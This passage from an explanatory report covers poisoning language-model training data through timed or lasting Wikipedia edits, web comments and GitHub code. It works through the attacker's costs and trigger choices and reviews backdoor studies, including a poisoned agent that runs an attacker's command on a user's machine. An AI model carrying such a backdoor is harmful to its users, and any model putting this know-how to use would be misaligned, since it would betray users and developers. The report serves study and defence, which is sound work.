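Developers can download a snapshot of Wikipedia, take its pages from a web crawl (a collection of pages saved by an automated program), or use a feed. Wikimedia Enterprise offers bulk snapshots, the latest version of any article on request, and a real-time stream of every change.

Whether an edit that editors later undo stays in a developer's copy depends on the route. A snapshot preserves the edit permanently if the article contained it at the time of copying. A developer who uses the stream also receives the correction and ends up with the corrected article. A crawl may capture either version or both.

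Old snapshots can stay in use for years. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 developers took their Wikipedia text from Dolma, an earlier corpus. The Olmo 3 developers also used Dolma's Wikipedia text, which dates from March 2023. An edit in place that month could therefore reach two generations of models.

### Catching the snapshot

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed how someone could get a short-lived edit into a permanent snapshot of Wikipedia. English Wikipedia was then producing snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying every article took nearly a day, but the software went through them in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made shortly before the predicted time would have to last only until the software copied the page.

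They tested this without editing Wikipedia, by using 18 months of its public history to measure how long edits stood before they were reverted. Half lasted about five minutes or less, but almost a third lasted more than an hour, and the average was 2.5 hours. From these times and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that someone could have poisoned the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tended to be more exposed because their snapshots take less time to make and are easier to predict.

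The 6.5% figure is more useful as a rough chance that one well-timed edit gets into the training data than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. It assumes one attempt per article, and Carlini and colleagues used cautious estimates of the timing, so a persistent attacker might do better on a chosen article. It also assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker or limit how fast they edit. Poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopaedia would mean attempting every article, which would take millions of edits in about a day, and Wikipedia would certainly stop that.

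Wikimedia has since changed how it makes snapshots, though its stated aim was to make the files more stable, not to protect against this attack. In January 2026 it decided to publish a new kind of export and stop making mid-month snapshots, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where its engineers track their work. Another Phabricator page, *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, describes the design, in which software builds the files from a continuously collected record of page changes.

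The new schedule gives an attacker fewer snapshots to target, but the dates are still predictable. The old system also still produces a widely used file of current articles. The new files come with checksums, codes that let anyone check that a download matches the original. These would reveal tampering with a file after publication, but not a bad edit that was already in an article when Wikimedia copied it.

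### Why a slow contributor needs lasting edits

A timed edit gets into one snapshot, and its author usually doesn't know which snapshot a developer will use. An edit that stands for four years gets into about 48 monthly snapshots, so its author doesn't need to know Wikimedia's schedule or the developer's plans.

The way developers remove duplicates can also favour lasting edits. When the Olmo 3 developers found nearly identical web pages, they kept the one with the most recent crawl date. If a slanted sentence stood for a week and a later crawl saved the corrected page, the corrected version would normally replace the slanted one. (This would not always work, because the developers divided the pages into 32 portions and looked for near-duplicates only within each.)

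The Pro-Animal Wikipedians' 125 edits show that a small group can add slanted but accurate material that survives ordinary review by other editors. Brazilek and colleagues also state that leading models have already learned from these edits, but they didn't test this, because their experiments trained small models directly on the edited text. Whether an edit has reached a particular model depends partly on how old its developer's copy of Wikipedia is.

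### Extraction, filtering and duplicates

After copying a web page, developers use software to extract the main text and discard menus, advertisements and code. Some text is already missing by then, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts and so misses any article that a script loads. DFRLab found that this had kept articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese websites run by PR firms, out of the archive. For a similar reason, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in crawled pages.

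Developers next filter the documents and remove duplicates. According to *Olmo 3*, its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original. The developers then scored the remaining documents for quality to decide which to use and how often.

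Removing duplicates makes it less useful to post the same long text on many pages. But the Olmo 3 developers targeted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, so a short comment repeated on many different pages could stay in all of them.

Developers can also remove duplicates of Wikipedia's text. Those who built MobileLLM-R2, a family of small models that run on users' own devices, found Wikipedia in two of their sources. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports that removing exact copies and documents with very similar meanings cut their data by 11.6%. Under such a test, two versions of an article that differ by one sentence would almost certainly count as duplicates. The developers' rule for choosing between duplicates would determine which one version remained.

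### The HalfLife estimate

In July 2026 Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, an analysis of how much planted text would get through all these steps. They studied automated comments on ordinary web pages, using the open tools that produced Olmo 3's training data.

They first examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies with short questions and answers of their own. The extraction software kept 71.9% of this planted text. Of the pages where it survived, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. Together the filters let through about 5.5%. This gives:

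chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = about 0.13%

The 0.13% applies to a random page from the crawl, and most of those pages have no comments. Someone who posted only on pages with comments would get about 4% of the posts into the corpus (71.9% × 5.5%), provided the crawler visited those pages. But only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. The estimate also leaves out moderators who delete comments and sites that block bots. It covers only one set of filters, and the leading AI companies may use stricter ones.

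Graf and colleagues also had a model repeatedly revise comments to get them past the filters, using feedback from earlier attempts, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of one.

The Olmo 3 developers took whole copies of the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia, removed the formatting codes and dropped only pages of 25 words or fewer. They relied on Wikipedia's reputation instead of judging each article's quality.

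| Step | Comment on a web page, from Graf and colleagues | Edit to Wikipedia, from *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|
| Finding somewhere to post | 3.4% of pages had comments | Most articles are open to editing |
| Lasting until someone copies the page | Not measured | Depends on Wikipedia's editors |
| Extraction | 71.9% of planted text survived | Software removed formatting codes |
| Filtering and selection | 5.5% of pages passed | About 64% of documents used in the main phase |

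The pool had 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 4.24 million of them (64%) contributed text to the main phase of training. Sampling seems to have excluded the rest, so a slanted article had about the same chance of inclusion as an accurate one.

### How many edits it takes

Suppose a manipulator wants slanted text in n of the articles a model trains on, and edits each article only once. Let s be the chance that an edit survives until the developer's snapshot, and f the chance that the article then gets into the training text. Each edit adds s × f slanted articles on average, so:

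attempts needed = n ÷ (s × f)

For example, suppose n is 50, s is 60% (an invented figure) and f is 64%, as for Olmo 3. The manipulator then needs 50 ÷ (0.60 × 0.64), or about 130 edits. By chance, 130 edits will often produce fewer than 50 slanted articles. A 95% chance of getting at least 50 would require about 155 edits, if each edit's fate is independent of the others. In practice, editors who expose an account may check its other edits and remove many of them together.

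At the 4% rate, getting 50 comments into a corpus would take about 1,300 posts. That is ten times the 130 lasting edits needed on Wikipedia, but a bot could post the comments with much less work than a person would need to make the edits. Wikipedia's main advantage for a manipulator is therefore being able to choose the article, not getting text into a corpus more easily.

Reputation can raise s on Wikipedia, because people may check a familiar editor's work less carefully. If editors removed 75% of a newcomer's slanted edits, s would be 25% and the manipulator would need about 313 edits instead of 130. Reputation had no effect on f for Olmo 3, because the developers didn't consider who had written an article. On Stack Overflow, reputation can raise f as well, since some developers choose answers by their votes.

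### What survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting by a model affects planted text. They prepared more than 250 documents for each of four kinds of poison and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each document, paragraph by paragraph, in a style like Wikipedia's.

Claims that one company or product was better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents. Two cruder kinds of manipulation, random characters after a trigger and word-for-word repetition of a question, survived in only 1.2% and 1.0%. When a trigger was paired with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A model trained on the rewritten text would therefore mostly see the harmful answers without the trigger meant to produce them.

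Paraphrasing is therefore a fairly good defence against a backdoor that depends on exact characters, but a much weaker one against slanted claims. The claims in this test were blunt, such as that pilots prefer Boeing planes to Airbus ones. A slant that depends on a single "although" might disappear more easily. A slant created by leaving something out should nearly always survive, because paraphrasing doesn't normally add facts that are missing from the source. If the article on the chemical supplier no longer mentions the pollution fine, the paraphrase probably won't either.

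### Looking for propaganda in a real model

HalfLife simulates how edits enter a training corpus. In tests published in April 2026, DFRLab instead looked for traces of propaganda in a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. This large pretrained model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. DFRLab gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest.

One article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab then tried Reliable Russian News, a site in the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content.

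DFRLab concluded that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a model's training data. This is surely right, since Meta runs its own filters. But the failed test doesn't show that those filters removed the propaganda site. Models mostly memorise text that they see many times, and they can learn a claim without being able to recite the article it came from. The RT story was a single article with at least 17 archived copies, whereas the 10,000 pages could have been thousands of different articles with only a copy or two of each. In that case, the model might have failed to reproduce them even if Meta had trained it on every one. A different opening sentence might also have produced a different result.

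The successful test is stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long article almost word for word unless its text was in the training data. But the text may have come from somewhere other than Common Crawl, since other sites could have reprinted it. The test also does not show that the model treats the story as true. A pretrained model given the start of a propaganda article will tend to continue the propaganda, but it might still answer accurately if asked about the laboratories directly.

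The model was too old to have learned from most of the Pravda network's material, which appeared after December 2023. Common Crawl had archived only 37 of the network's English-language articles by November 2024, but a year later it had archived about 40,000. Developers of newer models can avoid these articles by excluding the network's sites from their data. It wouldn't make sense to exclude all of Wikipedia over a few bad articles, so developers need more selective defences there.

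### What developers can do

One such defence is to keep provenance records, which show where and when the developer obtained each document. For Wikipedia, these should include which version of each article the developer used. When investigators expose a network of accounts, the developer could find the affected articles and replace them before training the next model. This would have been useful for the article on AGRA, because editors restored the missing criticism only in 2026.

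Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance for filtering too, by giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account. Applied strictly, this rule would count against Wikipedia, which lets people edit most articles without registering. It would also do nothing about a manipulator who has registered and built up years of good edits.

Developers can also compare versions of a page, and Graf and colleagues propose treating user-written text as riskier if it appeared between one crawl and the next. This should work well against timed edits, which disappear by the next snapshot, but a lasting edit stays in every later snapshot, just as a genuine improvement does. Wikimedia Enterprise counts more than two million updates a day across its projects, so treating everything new as suspicious would flag far too much.

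Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them from an edit timed to the snapshot. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day, giving trusted editors time to find problems, and then apply their corrections. They estimated that this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a delay of five minutes.

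Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, not slanted edits that nobody noticed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail against gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers. A year's delay would catch more but leave the model's knowledge out of date, and the AGRA edits would still have got through. Letting trusted editors correct a snapshot would also make their status more valuable to an infiltrator.

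Finally, developers can use information about the quality of edits. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies "credibility signals" with each article, including the estimated chance that editors will revert the latest change, whether the page is protected, and how long its latest editor has been active. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that a developer can wait for the next version if the latest edit looks risky. The signals provide context but don't filter out edits, so the developer has to decide how to use them.

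A patient manipulator would look good on most of these measures, with an old account, many edits and perhaps some special rights. The revert score can also raise doubts about edits that look harmless. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify part of the summary box of the 2024 Olympics article. That edit's score was a 72% chance of being reverted.

Wikimedia Enterprise warns that one edit can't establish trust, even if the most trusted editor made it, and that trust grows as other people revise the article. Relying on later revisions works well for the Olympics, but the article on the chemical supplier may go years without another careful reader. The same data include how many people have an article on their watchlists, which was 527 for the Olympics. This number may be more useful than any information about the editor, because it gives a rough idea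 of whether anyone would have noticed a slanted change. Developers could check articles with few watchers against other sources before training on them.

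## How many documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger

The number of documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor depends heavily on what the backdoor makes the model do. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a rare phrase, at every model and corpus size tested. Making an AI agent run an attacker's command with any reliability took about half a million documents, and 250 had no effect.

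### A share of the corpus

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most tests, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Three of the attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or answer harmful requests when it saw a trigger. A fourth had no trigger and aimed to shift the model's beliefs.

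The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training, and three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, which often made the answers incoherent but no less safe. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. It still worked clearly when only 0.001% of tokens, or one in 100,000, were poisoned.

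If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, the growth of corpora protects models well. For Olmo 3, 0.1% of the main training phase would be 5.9 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia text in the developers' data pool. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach 0.27% through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied the 6.5% of articles that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could poison by Wikipedia's share of an earlier OLMo corpus, which they took to be 4.3%. For Olmo 3, where Wikipedia's share is about 0.04%, the same calculation gives only 0.003%. That would be enough for the gibberish attack, but it is far below the rate at which Zhang and colleagues tested the other attacks.

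However, all the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments couldn't show whether the share of poisoned text mattered or the total amount of it.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the full account of the gibberish experiment by Anthropic and its partners. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of limited computing power. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text.

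The researchers tested eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the resulting text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the average rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

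The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest.

The two studies agree more closely in token counts than in their headline percentages. Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked with a million tokens of poison but didn't clearly work with 100,000, the next lower amount they tested. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with about 170,000. The minimum for this simple backdoor seems to be a few hundred thousand tokens in both studies.

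### Why more clean text doesn't help

Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poisoned documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behavior. Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution. Anthropic's published charts fit this explanation, since the backdoor took hold after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two larger models and after 150 to 250 in the smallest.

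That explanation is probably incomplete. In experiments that kept the model the same size and varied the amount of clean text fourfold, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed, so there was little dilution to make up for. A simpler reason is that almost nothing in ordinary text competes with a rare trigger.

Experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) mostly also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples they needed changed little. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in an agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

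Clean data can even help the attacker. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples to make it answer in German whenever a user gave the name Michael. The backdoor worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. A Wikipedia editor has no access to fine-tuning data, so these results matter here only as a warning against relying on clean data to dilute poisoned data.

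### Whether the backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. They also planted a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, in a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters. When they continued pretraining on clean text, this backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

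Next they trained the model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This test favours the defender, though, because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it, unless the planted behaviour is something safety training already discourages.

Further training on ordinary, clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It removed Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor but not their gibberish one. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that initially worked every time. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing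 tasks, the rates were 44% and 55%, respectively.

Gibberish is also a very easy behaviour to plant, and although it might disrupt a chatbot, it can't persuade anyone. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training the models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Backdoors in agents

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They examined whether poison in pretraining alone could make an agent download and run an attacker's program on its user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used example answers, training on preferred responses and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn the models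 into agents that type commands.

The 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens. At an average of about 200 tokens per poisoned document, that is roughly 500,000 documents.

The backdoor survived all the clean post-training. The more effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might mention without the attacker's involvement. For 92.7% of requests containing such a path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The middle model did so for 51.9% of requests and the smallest for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

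Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, because a working agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. Even on a single try, the largest agent produced the command 50.9% of the time.

A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger. The largest agent produced the command on 1.8% of single tries, and for 10.5% of requests it did so at least once in 32 tries. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 tries for about 44% of requests, so the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the others.

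The increase with model size is a bad sign for leading models, which are far larger. But the evidence covers only three model sizes, and the results for the middle one with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs.

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. For each amount, the table shows the finished agents' success rates across the model sizes and triggers tested, where at least one hit in 32 tries counts as a success.

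| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0–1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6–20.8% in three runs |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 2.1–92.7%, averaged over three runs for each size and trigger |

The 2,500 documents contained slightly more text in total than Souly and colleagues' 250, yet the backdoor hardly worked, so the documents' short length doesn't explain the difference. A specific command may be harder to learn than gibberish, and this backdoor also had to survive post-training before the researchers measured it. The experiments don't show which of these mattered more.

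All the results in the table are for poison written as ordinary technical prose. Imitation conversations, which a filter could spot more easily, succeeded much less often, at a rate of 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Poison can therefore work without looking unusual, particularly on GitHub and Stack Overflow, where technical prose is normal. Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands, not subtler behaviour such as writing a different security flaw into each program. For fixed commands, they recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, which works even if nobody knows the trigger.

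### Poisoned code models

Research on poisoning programming tools began with much smaller models. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked programs that suggest code as a programmer types. Their training corpus came from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, and most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files. They aimed to make the program suggest an insecure option, such as an outdated form of encryption, wherever a programmer had to choose a setting. That ordinary choice was the trigger, so the attacker didn't need to get a strange phrase into anyone's code.

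Schuster and colleagues succeeded both by adding files to the training data and by tampering with the model directly. The added files had to follow the rules of the programming language but didn't have to work, because training software doesn't run them. The researchers noted that 600 stars could put a repository among the 5,000 most popular in Python, and that sockpuppet accounts could supply those stars.

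Later papers, including *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), tried to make the poison harder for reviewers and security tools to recognise. Some of these attacks don't use public sources. In *Poison with Style* (2026), by Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, the attacker publishes a tampered model and hopes that programmers will use it, so the results don't show whether planted files on GitHub would work.

In the latest study in this line, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried to use less poison. They fine-tuned small models that check or repair code, and searched for the training examples in which a trigger would have the most effect. When they poisoned 0.1% of the examples for a model that looks for security flaws, two of their triggers produced the attacker's chosen verdict 70.7% and 73.9% of the time. Unpoisoned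 models gave that verdict about 56% of the time, so the attack added only 14 and 18 percentage points. Poisoning randomly chosen examples added two to four points.

Lee et al. and *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) both point out that developers may never collect the planted code. The experiments bypass this problem by putting the poisoned code directly into the training data.

### 250 Wikipedia articles

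English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so 250 of them is about 0.004%. One person could edit that many in a few weeks. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments on random web pages would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. On Wikipedia, far fewer attempts would be enough if the edits stayed up.

Gibberish wouldn't stay up on Wikipedia. Even if an attacker timed the edits to a snapshot, getting 250 of them into it would take about 3,800 attempts at Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% success rate, and editors and bots would almost certainly notice. A good reputation wouldn't help much, because even a veteran editor couldn't persuade others to keep random characters in an article. If developers paraphrased the text, they would also remove most of the gibberish that was left.

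A slow contributor therefore has to write prose that other editors accept, and a small amount may not be enough. In the agent study, all the 250-document runs failed. The smallest amount that achieved a success rate above 1.4% was 50,000 documents, which would require changing about 0.7% of English Wikipedia. By the earlier estimates, that many edits would take one person about four years, or cost about $44,000 with AI agents. Each edit would also have to link the trigger to the same command, and editors would have little reason to keep computer commands in an encyclopaedia.

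The text would fit in better on GitHub, but the attacker could put it in new repositories there without earning anyone's trust. Years of good behaviour would be a poor way to prepare for an attack that needs tens of thousands of documents.

These comparisons are rough, because nobody has published a test of backdoors planted through realistic Wikipedia edits. The poisoned documents in these experiments were mostly or entirely about the trigger, whereas an edit usually adds a sentence or two to a long article, so each edit should be less effective. Repetition could make the edits more effective. At the 6.4 passes used for Soofi S, 40 poisoned articles would appear about 250 times in total during training. It is unknown whether repeating one article six times teaches a backdoor as well as six different articles would.

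When a model sees the documents could matter too. Some developers give Wikipedia more weight in a late phase of pretraining, which Hu and colleagues' models didn't have. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' had 4 billion, so neither study shows what happens in today's leading models.

A hidden trigger is also poorly suited to most people who would want to manipulate Wikipedia, because it has no effect until somebody types the rare phrase or an agent reads it. A company that wants better publicity would rather have the model respond to the company's own name.

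## How much text it takes to change what a model says about a subject

Researchers have shifted small models' preferences between two companies with a few hundred thousand tokens of planted text, but ordinary post-training removed most of the shift. A few Wikipedia edits could supply far less text than that on one question. Edits might have more effect when few other sources cover the subject, but nobody has measured this in a finished chatbot.

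### Competition from other text

Planted praise for Boeing has to compete with all the other text about the company in the corpus, such as news reports and accident investigations, while a backdoor's rare trigger has little competing text.

A crude model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a corpus contains N statements on some question, a share p of them favour one side, and the trained model favours that side in the same proportion. To raise the share from p to q, a manipulator has to add:

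statements needed = N × (q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

Raising the share of statements that take one view of a subject from 50% to 60% requires adding a quarter as many statements as the corpus already has about that subject. That would be 50,000 new statements if the corpus has 200,000 about Boeing, but only two if it has eight about a minor chemical supplier.

Some languages have so little text online that almost every subject is thinly covered, and a government's account of events is one of few available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million articles from state media, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

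### How a model learns a fact

An obscure subject also has a disadvantage for a manipulator, because a model may not retain something it rarely trains on. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using partly trained copies of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining them on OLMo's usual data but inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, which the models couldn't have learned about earlier.

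In one version of the experiment, a model trained on each passage once. In another, it trained on each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, and in a third, it trained on ten paraphrases. The researchers then tracked the probability the model assigned to the right words in three kinds of test sentence. Some repeated a sentence from the passage, some reworded one, and some stated a conclusion that required combining several.

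The model gave the right words a higher probability soon after each exposure, then lost part of that gain as it trained on other text. The gain was largest for sentences repeated from the training text and smallest for conclusions that required combining facts. Ten identical copies produced bigger gains than ten paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, so both versions ended at about the same level. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones.

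A model therefore learns a fact over repeated exposures only if each one comes before the gain from the last has faded. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why models learn so little about rarely mentioned subjects. Few other sentences about the chemical supplier would compete with a slanted one, but even at the 6.4 passes used for Soofi S, the slanted sentence would appear only about six times in 26.7 trillion tokens. The model would be more likely to learn it if other websites copied or reworded it, if the developer had a model paraphrase the article many times, or if it appeared late in training.

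The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one did. This suggests that leading models need fewer exposures, but the experiment can't show how few. Models that had already trained on more text didn't learn new facts any faster.

### Planted preferences

Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiments included one attack without a trigger. It covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons with a false planted answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, they generated 50 questions, each with two answers, one favoring each side. They used 40 questions in the poison and kept ten for testing.

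After clean post-training, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, by up to about 20 percentage points. In one sample answer, the 7-billion-parameter model made up areas for Texas and California to support the claim that Texas is the smaller state.

The researchers tested this attack only with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or 100 million tokens. If they divided these evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A 100-word Wikipedia paragraph, repeated 6.4 times, provides fewer than a thousand tokens, so a manipulator would need more than a thousand such paragraphs about HP and Epson to match that amount. Much less text might also have worked, but the researchers tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor.

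Graf and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates for preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on data that included poisoned text about one pair of companies. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, the largest model favoured the company promoted by the poisoned text 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did before post-training, and 2.6 points more often after it. When 0.001% were poisoned, the shift was still 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after.

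The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poison rate meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. To make results easier to compare across models, the table groups them by the approximate number of planted tokens instead of by percentage.

| Planted tokens | Model | Clean and planted text together | Shift before post-training |
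|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million parameters | 2.6 billion tokens | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28 billion | 17.6 points |

In the first and last pairs of rows, similar amounts of poison had similar effects even though one corpus was 11 times larger and presumably had about 11 times as much ordinary text about the companies. The middle pair fits less well, but the crude competition model predicts a much bigger difference than appears in any of the three pairs.

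One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, as Chang and colleagues found. Another may be that ordinary text rarely answers questions like whether pilots prefer Boeing or Airbus, so the training data may have contained few answers besides the planted ones, even though both companies are famous. If so, a manipulator could target a well-known subject by choosing a question that other sources rarely answer.

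Post-training removed about 86% of the 19-point shift. What remained may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies, and a tenth as much poison left a slightly larger shift of 3.3 points. Most of the tests also used poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which Wikipedia editors wouldn't accept. Without the user and assistant labels, the largest model's shift was 18.2 points before post-training and −0.3 after.

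It is unclear why the preferences survived better in Zhang and colleagues' models, which were as large or larger. The two groups used different post-training data. Zhang and colleagues also put their poisoned text in the conversation formats of five existing chatbots, which may have helped it carry over into a chatbot's answers.

Both groups compared the probabilities of prepared answers instead of letting the models write their own. A small change in probability may never change an answer that a user reads. The planted text was also far more repetitive than any set of Wikipedia edits would be. At the highest rate, the largest model must have trained on each of its 40 planted exchanges tens of thousands of times.

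### Medical misinformation

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced parts of The Pile with false medical articles written by ChatGPT. According to *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, they trained six models on the altered data, and medical experts reviewed 5,400 samples of the models' text.

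Replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Standard tests didn't reveal the damage, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

This is better evidence than a comparison of prepared answers, and it concerns a subject about which plenty of accurate text exists. But the increase was modest, and the models were similar in design to GPT-3, which is far behind current systems. Two thousand false articles about vaccines also wouldn't last on Wikipedia. The researchers were considering ordinary web pages, including pages with text hidden from human readers.

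*It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* estimates that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes the poisoned share of the training data must stay the same. If the number of planted tokens matters more, as it seems to in several of Graf and colleagues' results, far fewer articles might be enough.

The study's supplement reports that in The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent medical terms, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. The same 2,000 articles would therefore make up a much larger share of a model's training text about a little-used drug than about depression. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which a Wikipedia editor can't change.

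Alber's team also built a defence that compares a model's medical statements with a database of known relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. This could work for false medical claims, but there is no comparable database for checking whether an article is too favourable to a chemical supplier.

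### State media

The best evidence that planted text can change a post-trained model's answers comes from a study of propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had little Chinese training data, and pretrained it further on government-scripted Chinese news articles. They then gave it ordinary post-training in English and asked it political questions in Chinese.

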